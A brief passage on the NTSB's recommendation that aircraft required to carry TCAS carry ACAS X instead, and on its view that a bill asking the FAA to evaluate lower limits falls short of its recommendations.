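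The NTSB wants aircraft that must carry TCAS to carry ACAS X instead, and wants the FAA to explore lower limits (AIN, 2026). A bill the NTSB reviewed would require the FAA to evaluate whether lower limits are feasible, but the board says the bill doesn't fully implement its recommendations.
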